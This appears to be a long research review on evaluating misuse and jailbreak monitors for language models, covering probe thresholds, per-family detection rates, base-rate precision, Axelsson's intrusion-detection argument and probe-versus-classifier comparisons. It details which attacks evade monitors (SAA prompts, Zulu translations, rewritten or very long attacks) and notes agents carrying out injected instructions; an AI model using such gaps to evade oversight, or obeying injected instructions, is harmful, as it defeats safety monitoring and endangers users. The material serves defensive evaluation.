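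In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. The probe on Llama-3.1 had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test data both included examples from every dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. At the same nominal threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate (FPR) was 0.4% on Dolly, 7.6% on another set of user prompts and 17.4% on Enron emails. A single pooled FPR for such a probe would mostly reflect how many emails were in the test.

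Text classifiers have the same problem when the kind of attack changes, so it is not a reason to choose them over detectors that read activations. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three published prompt injection detectors for an FPR of 1% on a clean benchmark, then changed the kind of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%.

A badly placed threshold is easier to fix than a detector with no signal. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports on a detector of backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model and set off by a hidden trigger. The detector separated triggered from clean prompts on four quite different types of traffic, but the clean scores differed between types, and so did the right threshold. The paper proposes setting the threshold on representative traffic and leaving the detector unchanged. A developer with live traffic can do that and repeat it as usage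 changes, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on public datasets.

### High AUROC, few attacks caught

Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real-user prompts and looked at each jailbreak family separately. For the SAA family, MTK on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 but a TPR of 11.4% at a measured FPR of 5.4%. Under the normal model above, that AUROC would give a TPR of about 73% at the same FPR.

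The rest of the ROC curve explains the gap. When the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR jumps from 11.4% to 100%. Nearly all the SAA prompts have about the same score, and the threshold falls just above it. If they all had exactly the same score, and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.942, but the detector would catch none of the SAA prompts at an FPR of 5%. A slightly different sample of calibration prompts could have changed the result completely, so 11.4% should not be taken as a stable property of MTK. On Llama-3, however, the low TPR was stable, at 0.2% with an AUROC of 0.918.

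The released SAA prompts are all variations on one request, so the detector might have been failing only on that request. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts in the same form, each with a different harmful request. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, but 99.9% on Mistral.

Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable jailbreak family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. Nine still did without SAA, mostly because of jailbreaks translated into Zulu.

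These results are for a 5% false positive rate, which is far too high for most deployments. At 1%, no internal detector averaged a true positive rate above 41.6% across the twelve families.

| Model | Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 5% budget | Mean TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-2 | Perplexity (text only) | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |
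| Llama-3 | MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | MTK | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | MTK | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |
| Vicuna | Linear probe | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK had a higher AUROC than the plain probe and caught more attacks at the 5% false-alarm budget, but at 1% the probe caught about twice as many as MTK. The perplexity baseline is a real example of the invented monitor that detects some attacks and performs at chance on the rest. On Llama-2, its AUROC was barely above chance, but at the 1% budget it caught more attacks than MTK with fewer false alarms. About half of its average detection rate came from SAA, an attack family that it caught every time and the internal detectors missed entirely at that budget.

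A low TPR can have two causes, which need different fixes. The probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of only 0.586 for SAA, so it hardly distinguished those prompts from harmless ones, and no threshold would have helped. MTK on the same model ranked SAA prompts above most harmless prompts but not above the highest-scoring 5%. To fix this, engineers would need to find out what those high-scoring harmless prompts have in common and train against them.

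Work on other kinds of monitoring has found similar gaps. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, combined activation probes with text features to recognise high-stakes conversations, and got an AUROC of 0.957 but a TPR of only 64.2% at a threshold meant to keep the FPR under 5%. A second monitor predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an injected instruction. Its AUROC over individual runs was 0.922, but with the same 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases where the agent carried out the instruction. That test was small, with two fewer cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance, but a useful alarm would be unlikely to miss all 38.

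One response is to train or select probes on only the left part of the curve, using the "partial" area below some FPR. Gao tried this on a monitor that predicts refusals. Using the area up to an FPR of 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but it raised the TPR at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1% and also reduced false alarms. A version aimed at 5% did much worse than the original, cutting the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. The first result shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can be the wrong choice, but the second shows that using the partial area is not yet a reliable way to find a better one.

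### Catching one family and losing others

The natural response to a family of attacks that a detector misses is to add examples of it. Tehabsim and colleagues did this by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious references in MTK's reference bank with prompts in the form of SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and resetting the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts. The figures are means over three banks.

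| Model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA examples added | Other eleven families: control | Other eleven families: SAA examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the repair achieved complete coverage of SAA but lowered detection of other attack families by six or seven points. On Llama-2, it barely lowered detection of the other families. On Mistral, it did not achieve complete coverage of SAA and eliminated most detection of the other families.

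The trade-off arises because every prompt's score depends on the same bank. New malicious references change the counts for harmless prompts and other jailbreaks as well as for SAA, so the outlier detector learns a different normal pattern and the threshold moves. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that MTK flags departures from the normal pattern in either direction and does not measure how malicious a prompt is, which makes the effect of new references hard to predict.

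When the bank was redrawn at random, with the test prompts and the rest of the detector held fixed, the detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, while the overall AUROC varied comparatively little. The random seeds supplied with MTK ranked first out of about 50 by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but results from those seeds alone probably overstate the method's performance.

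It is less clear how far this applies to probes, because the controlled replacement was tested only on MTK. A probe has no reference bank after training, but its training examples determine w, and a new w changes every score in much the same way. In a related case, Kale and Vishwanath's probes became worse at catching plain attacks at the default threshold after harmless look-alikes were added to the training data.

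### How far these results reach

The models in *Beyond AUROC* date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. Its linear probe was trained on 1,600 prompts that included none of the tested jailbreaks, and it lacked the training data and pooling of a production probe. Anthropic's streaming probe missed about 1.4% of its red-teamers' attacks at an FPR of 0.1% on WildChat. Probes can therefore achieve high detection at a low FPR, at least on a fixed set of attacks like those in training, so 41.6% is not an upper limit for the approach.

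Some of the samples are also small. One family has 19 prompts, and MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2 (95% confidence interval 49% to 91%), but the averages give this family the same weight as families with 500 prompts. The evaluation used 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, so a 1% FPR corresponds to five false alarms. The measured rates at that target ranged from 0.4% to 2%.

The study is also limited because its labels mark prompts as attacks whether or not the attack worked. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automated judge had rated harmful, Tehabsim and colleagues found only three that would help someone do harm. Missing a jailbreak does no harm if the model would have refused it or answered with nonsense. The miss rates measure how often detectors fail to recognise known jailbreaks, and the rate of successful misuse could be much lower.

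### How much harmless data a low FPR needs

A test set of 500 harmless prompts is too small to measure an FPR of 0.05%. At that rate, the expected number of false alarms is 0.25, so most such tests would find none, just as they would if the true rate were 0.01%.

The number needed follows from a short calculation. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent harmless exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the FPR is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

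n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05%, n is 5,990. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, zero events in n trials puts the rate below roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when they read about operations with no complications so far. By the same rule, zero false positives on 500 prompts shows only that the FPR is below 0.6%.

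Six thousand exchanges are enough only if the monitor raises no alarms. One alarm raises the requirement to about 9,500 exchanges, and three raise it to about 15,500. Even a monitor with a true FPR of 0.025%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 6,000 exchanges. With 30,000 exchanges, it could raise up to eight alarms and still pass, so its chance of passing would be about 66%. A single false alarm can matter a lot when the thing sought is rare. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) work through a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000, where one false positive in 13,000 tests instead of none reduces precision from 100% to 4.9%.

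Gao applies the same formula to the data used for setting a threshold. Being 95% confident that a threshold keeps the FPR below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. With exactly 59, the only threshold that qualifies is the highest score among them, which keeps the FPR low but misses cases that a lower threshold would catch. In the test on high-stakes conversations, Gao had 69 harmless cases for calibration, and the resulting threshold gave an FPR of 0.7%, well under the 5% limit. Some of the missed detections in that test were due to the small sample.

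The 6,000 exchanges have to be independent. Twenty turns from each of 300 conversations would not qualify, because a user whose first question about toxicology sets off the probe will probably set it off again. The exchanges also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will see. Gao's thresholds for the injection monitor had enough calibration data for a 10% false-positive budget, but they still flagged 18.7% to 20% of the harmless attempts in the test cases. Gao estimates that if the calibration and test cases did not really differ, the chance of a rate as high as 18.7% would be under 0.2%.

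A random sample of live traffic resembles what the monitor will see in use, but its exchanges aren't labelled as benign or as attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, 6,000 random exchanges would contain about six attacks, and a good monitor should flag most of them. So someone has to read each flagged exchange before counting it as a false alarm.

### What a usable evaluation reports

To judge whether a monitor is good enough, developers need the TPR at a stated FPR, with the threshold fixed before the test. The right FPR depends on the consequences of errors, but 1% is a loose target for a monitor that acts on its own, and 5% is useful mainly for comparison with older papers. The report should name the source of the harmless traffic and give the number of false alarms as well as the rate. If the traffic includes distinct kinds, such as chat, code and email, the report should give a separate FPR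 for each.

Evaluations should report detection rates separately for each family of attacks, with the number of prompts in each, because an average of 57% can include a family that is detected only 11% of the time. When results depend on a random seed or the choice of reference data, the spread over many runs is more informative than the best run. A ROC curve on logarithmic axes lets readers find the detection rate at whatever false positive rate they can accept.

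The report also has to state what counts as one case. Gao calculates that an FPR of 5% per attempt becomes 40% per task if an agent makes ten independent attempts. At an FPR of 0.05% per turn, a harmless session of 100 turns would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. The true figure is probably lower because turns in a session are not independent. Still, a developer who pauses the whole session at the first flag needs to measure the rate per session.

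The linear probe on Llama-3 used a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, with a target FPR of 1%. It raised two false alarms on 500 other harmless prompts from the same source, which is consistent with a true rate between 0.05% and 1.4% for that traffic. The probe caught 41.6% of attacks on average over twelve families, and none of the 500 SAA prompts.

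## What does a flag mean when attackers are rare?

A monitor's precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are attacks, depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, fewer than 2% of the exchanges it flags are attacks.

### From the base rate to precision

Suppose this monitor screens a million exchanges. Ten are attacks, and it flags nine of them. The other 999,990 are harmless, and it flags about 500 of those. Precision is 9 out of 509, or 1.8%. With π for the base rate, the general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule:

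precision = (TPR · π) / (TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π))

With the TPR fixed at 90%, precision is:

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.89% | 8.3% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.89% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.18% |

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flag is real equal the odds of an attack before the flag times the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800, which turns odds of 1 to 99,999 into about 1 to 56. For half of the flags to be real, the ratio would have to be 99,999, which at the same TPR means an FPR of about 1 in 110,000. By the rule of three, confirming an FPR that low would take roughly 330,000 independent harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

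*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about predicting violent crime, stresses that this bound holds for any classifier and for human judgement. In the example, a perfect TPR would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 3.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that when one input in ten is an injection, 89% of the flags from its fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier are correct. With the same classifier and threshold, the figure falls to 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand.

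Precision also depends on what the harmless traffic contains. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. Its alerts are right 7.6% of the time when 2% of runs are attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% are attacks. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. If it catches 80% of attacks, the rate its threshold was set to achieve, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% if they were all difficult.

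### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Network security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system reads a computer's activity logs and raises an alarm when the activity looks like a break-in. Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event it detects is.

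Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers and users, and one security officer who probably has other duties. The site produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records, or 2 in 100,000, belong to an intrusion. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

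With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the system raises about one false alarm a day. If it catches every intrusion, 66% of its alarms are real, and with a more realistic TPR of 70%, 58% are. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, which an officer might find tolerable, but only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected that people would then stop caring about the alarms.

Axelsson had little evidence for that last step, which depends on how people respond to false alarms. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he noted that nobody had done experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. He relied instead on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeated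 old burglars' advice that the best time to get past an alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it.

Axelsson's target was therefore an FPR below 1 in 100,000 per event. In 1999 he doubted that any type of detector could reach it while catching at least half of the intrusions. A year later he compared the target with published test results and became less sure of this. Every system that looked for unusual behaviour raised at least ten times too many false alarms, but a few others came close to the target, including the best system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. He suspected that the DARPA test produced too few false alarms because the background traffic had not changed between training and testing. Still, he wrote that proving detectors could not meet the target would take as much work as proving they could.

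He also acknowledged that the base rate was a guess, that the model included only one kind of intrusion, and that the choice of ten records as the unit was somewhat arbitrary. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* later named the base-rate fallacy and the choice of unit as key obstacles to measuring how well intrusion detection systems work.

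### Replies to Axelsson

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, replied that neither a "required" false-alarm rate nor any other single accuracy figure settles whether a detector is worth using. What matters is the expected cost of errors. Let responding to a false alarm cost 1 and failing to respond to an intrusion cost C. If a share P of alarms are real, responding to an alarm costs 1 − P on average and ignoring it costs P · C. Responding is therefore cheaper whenever

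P > 1 / (1 + C)

Ulvila and Gaffney used C = 500 as an example, which puts the break-even precision at 0.2%. In the DARPA traffic, 43 of 660,000 sessions were attempted intrusions. For one of the detectors they modelled, the best setting at that base rate had a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 0.015%. By Bayes' rule, about 24% of its alarms would be real. That is well above the break-even precision, so responding to all of them would still minimise expected loss.

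For the monitor with 1.8% precision, responding to alarms is worthwhile if a missed attack does at least 56 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon, but much less obvious for minor policy violations. I think the reply succeeds against a fixed precision target, but it doesn't answer Axelsson's worry about the officer. The calculation assumes that someone responds properly to every alarm, and he argued that nobody will after enough false ones.

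Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, pointed out that precision is also a poor target by itself, because raising the threshold until only a few blatant cases cross it can push precision towards 100% while the TPR falls towards zero. They proposed plotting the TPR against precision for a given base rate. Because the base rate is uncertain and can change during operation, they compared detectors over a range of base rates. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives similar advice for defences against AI-generated impersonation.

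### How rare are serious attempts?

No developer appears to have published the share of its traffic that consists of attempts at catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, but these bans cover all of the company's policies, including its rule against use from unsupported regions. The eightfold rise could reflect stricter enforcement as easily as more misuse. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals, but most banned users never appealed, so these figures don't give an error rate for the other bans.

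The closest thing to a public count of catastrophic-risk requests comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. According to Pearl's (2026) summary, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons in summer 2025, and OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates the requests from that summer onward, so the period is unclear. If 500 out of 500 million users made such requests, the rate would be one user in a million. The rate per exchange could be even lower, because these users presumably asked about other things too. But the count leaves out anyone OpenAI did not detect.

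Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers fewer cases in more detail. It describes five biological research projects that could support weapons development, including one to make bird flu better adapted to mammals. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not assert that the scientists in the five cases intended harm. Whether such exchanges count as attacks depends partly on the definition, which could change the base rate severalfold.

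One in 100,000 is therefore only a working assumption. Requests for help with mass-casualty weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment, which OpenAI put at roughly 9 in 100,000 turns, so one in a million may be a better estimate for weapons requests. The rate will also vary between groups of users, and it could rise quickly if a jailbreak spreads online.

### What a flag rate leaves unknown

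A developer can measure the flag rate on live traffic without labelling anything. It is the denominator in Bayes' rule:

flag rate = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

When π is tiny, the first term is close to zero and the flag rate nearly equals the FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.05%, the flag rate is 0.0501% at a base rate of 1 in a million and 0.0509% at 1 in 100,000. So if attacks are that rare, the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured at Anthropic is a good estimate of their system's FPR on ordinary traffic.

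For the same reason, a developer can learn almost nothing about missed attacks from the flag rate. In a million exchanges with ten attacks, a monitor that catches nine raises about 509 flags, and one that catches none raises about 500. Chance alone moves the total by around 22 in either direction. With a billion exchanges, the chance variation would be small enough to tell the two monitors apart, but only if the developer already knew the FPR to within about 2% of its value.

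The flag rate limits how high the base rate can be. If the system flags 0.05% of traffic and catches at least 90% of attacks, at most about 1 exchange in 1,800 is an attack. This limit is too loose to be much use, and it depends on a true positive rate that nobody has measured on real attackers.

Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges is also unlikely to find missed attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a TPR of 90%, one exchange in a million is a missed attack, so reviewers would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Developers mostly learn about misses from red-teaming, where they already know which exchanges are attacks, and from investigations prompted by other clues. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the final system refused more production traffic than the cascade without probes, 0.050% against 0.036%, but had a lower rate of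 serious breaches in red-teaming. The breach counts were only one and five, but nobody could have told from these refusal rates which system had the lower breach rate.

### From exchanges to accounts

Developers ban whole accounts, which give them more evidence than a single exchange does. But an honest user with more exchanges is also more likely to be falsely flagged, just as in a long session. At an FPR of 0.05%, a user with 1,000 independent harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false flag.

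A rule that bans users at the first flag would eventually ban a large share of heavy users. In theory, waiting for several flags works much better. Suppose every account has 1,000 exchanges and one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. The attacker makes ten attempts, and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each one.

| Flags needed for review | Honest accounts reviewed | Attackers reviewed | Reviewed accounts that are attackers |
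|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | almost 100% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 1.4% | almost 100% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.017% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.0014% | 99.8% | 88% |

In this example, only one exchange in a million is an attack, so a single flag would have a precision of 0.18%. Six flags on one account raise the precision to 88%.

Counting flags works mostly because false flags are assumed to be independent, but real ones cluster on particular users. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's first-generation text classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark and 26% of the chemistry questions in an expert-level benchmark. Larger classifiers generally did better. A chemist whose exchanges were wrongly flagged at even the lower rate would get about 15 false flags in 1,000 exchanges. If one honest account in 1,000 belonged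 to such a chemist, there would be ten of them for every attacker, and precision at six flags would fall from 88% to about 9%. Counting flags is therefore useful only if the developer also accounts for what each user normally works on.

Waiting for more signals also gives an attacker time to keep working. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal time to wait before acting against a user. In simulations, a simplified version of the optimal policy did better than applying Bayes' rule at each signal or acting after a fixed number of strikes. The wait may have to be short for misuse of a language model. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

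Attackers who have to experiment are easier to detect because each attempt can raise a flag. Even if a monitor caught only 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts would produce at least one flag 89% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one serious breach in about 198,000 red-team attempts. If the system had flagged only a tenth of those attempts, it would have raised nearly 20,000 flags, though these would have been spread across a group of red-teamers.

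The attacker risks being flagged repeatedly only until they find a bypass that works. Suppose an attacker makes 30 attempts, of which the monitor flags 27, and then reuses a successful bypass in 300 exchanges without being flagged. The monitor has caught 90% of the attempts during the search but only 8% of the attacker's exchanges overall. An account-level rule could use the 27 early flags to stop the attacker before most of the harm, but only if it acts quickly and the later exchanges come from the same account.

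BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI looks at behaviour and not just isolated interactions, but behaviour is often hard to follow across identities. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a single blocked request about the chikungunya virus led investigators to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, which is a good argument for following up rare flags. A ban may achieve little, however. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the platform, and the operator was back within days.

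### Does a cheap second look solve the problem?

Low precision hardly matters for a probe at the front of a cascade, where a flag only triggers a quick automated check. Anthropic's probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, at most one in 5,500 of those escalated exchanges is an attack. That precision is far too low to justify a ban, but it does no harm when the only consequence is running another model.

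But the same base-rate problem applies to whichever stage blocks the user. Anthropic's full system clears about 99% of what the probe escalates and flags 0.05% of all traffic. At the same base rate, no more than 2% of those final flags can be real attacks. The second stage greatly reduces the number of interruptions, but most of those that remain are still false alarms.

A second check improves precision less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose a probe has an FPR of 1%, a second classifier has an FPR of 0.1%, and each catches 90% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both flag 1 in 100,000 harmless exchanges and 81% of attacks. At a base rate of 1 attack in 100,000 exchanges, about 45% of the exchanges they both flag are attacks. If the second classifier also flags a tenth of the probe's false alarms, precision is only 0.8%. Some overlap is likely, because the harmless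 exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones that most resemble attacks.

A topic filter has a similar limit. Checking only conversations about biology raises the base rate among those checked, but it also removes the harmless conversations that are easy to classify, and the chemistry results suggest the FPR on the rest could be many times higher.

The objection is weakest when a person takes the second look. NTI's *Risky Business* describes OpenAI's biology safeguards as combining automated analysis of flagged conversations with human experts who can suspend accounts. Repeated false alarms don't change how a classifier scores the next case. But a reviewer who finds one real attack in every 50 or more cases is in much the same position as Axelsson's security officer, and may start to dismiss real attacks too.

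## How accurate are probes, alone and combined with a second check?

On fixed sets of attacks, the best published probes detect misuse about as well as text classifiers that need thousands of times as much computation. Combining a probe with a second check is usually more accurate than using the probe alone, and sometimes more accurate than using the second check alone. But accuracy varies widely with the kind of attack. In Google DeepMind's study of cyber misuse, one probe missed 3% of attacks placed in very long prompts and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise them.

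### Early comparisons with text classifiers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers in 2025, using questions about biological weapons. The classifiers came in five sizes from one model family, and the probes used activations from the largest model. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in altered forms and another 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get harmful replies from other models. The score was the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale.

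The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6% of the largest model's computation. With an exponential moving average, the probe performed between the classifiers that use 2% and 9%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a hybrid that retrained only the model's last layer to classify prompts and reused the activations from all the earlier layers. It did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25%, while adding roughly one layer's worth of computation. The red-teamers didn't know about any of these detectors, so the results don't show how the detectors would rank against people trying to evade them.

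McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar comparison for high-stakes conversations, many of which are harmless. Their probes on Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike the training data, comparable to text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At an FPR of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither could work alone if a false alarm directly affected the user.

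Training the probe on some examples from the test datasets' own sources made it outperform the best prompted model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text classifiers the same extra examples, so the result shows that a probe is easy to adapt, but not whether an adapted probe beats an adapted text classifier.

### Cyber attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made their tests differ from the training data. The ordinary traffic in the training set came from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic in the test set came from another. They set each threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to code, then tested only on coding prompts. The training set contained no long prompts, no jailbreaks and only 41 multi-turn attacks.

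They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify each input. In the table, the "selected probe" combines attention with ten-token windows.

| | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
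| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
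| Rewritten attacks | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The long-prompt results confirm the dilution calculation. Kramár and colleagues first discarded 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests also appeared in the training data. The published miss rates all correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231 prompts. If that is the total, the mean linear probe missed 229 attacks, the attention probe 203, the selected probe 7 and Flash 14. Chance could easily explain the difference between the selected probe and Flash, but not the difference between the selected probe and the attention probe.

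A monitor that flags nearly every long prompt will easily catch long attacks. One MultiMax probe missed none of the 231 long attacks, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A linear probe with an exponential moving average missed only 4, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations.

The selected probe had more trouble with disguised attacks than with long ones. The probe and Flash each missed 37 of the 431 short attacks in their plain form. Kramár and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack once, and used an automated judge to check that the model's replies were still harmful. The probe missed 183 of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 89. The researchers call this set "adaptive red teaming", but the rewriting used no feedback from the monitor.

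Flash catches more of the rewritten attacks than the probe partly because it flags more questions in general. It flagged 14.1% of the harmless security questions, about twice as many as the probe. Pro flagged the same number of harmless questions as the probe and missed 33.9% of the rewritten attacks. The probe trails Pro by 9 percentage points, compared with 22 for Flash.

Pooling also accounts for some of the gap. When Kramár and colleagues applied the MultiMax rule to the same kind of probe, it missed 23.0% of the rewritten attacks and flagged 12.8% of the security questions, both close to Flash's rates. They chose another version because this one's results varied much more between training runs. The MultiMax probe also flagged 1.9% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.7% for Flash. The 42% miss rate therefore describes one probe at one threshold, and a probe can miss considerably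 fewer disguised attacks if the developer accepts more false alarms.

The overall ranking depends on how much weight each type of error gets. In Kramár and colleagues' main table, Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper's text claims that one probe outperforms every language model tested. With their original weights, which counted a missed attack a fifth as much, the selected probe had a lower weighted error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). It used a higher threshold, which reduced false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.2%, but at that threshold it missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because such miss rates were too high. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% is four times the share of traffic that Anthropic's full system flags.

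The table may understate how accurate the mean linear probe can be. On a set of ordinary classification tasks, linear probes trained with the same software had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Better training might have lowered the 70% miss rate on known jailbreaks, but it would not have fixed the problem of averaging over a million tokens. The plain attention probe was among the best designs on the same tasks, where the training and test examples came from the same source. On Gemini, it failed only when prompts were far longer than any in its training data.

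### Weapons questions to Claude

Cunningham and colleagues also compared the all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers that judged the whole exchange. The larger classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was an internal model about a third of that size. They tested all three detectors on their 7,000 red-team exchanges, in which attackers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using thresholds at which each detector refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

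The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, doing better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. It learned from scores that another text classifier, based on Claude Sonnet 4, gave to the training exchanges. Ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well, so the probe did not need to copy a stronger classifier to get this result. It was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it.

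An attack counted as successful only if a language model judged the reply harmful and the monitor never flagged it. Even a flag near the end of the reply counted as a successful defence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this could understate how often attacks succeed, since a user may have received useful text before the flag.

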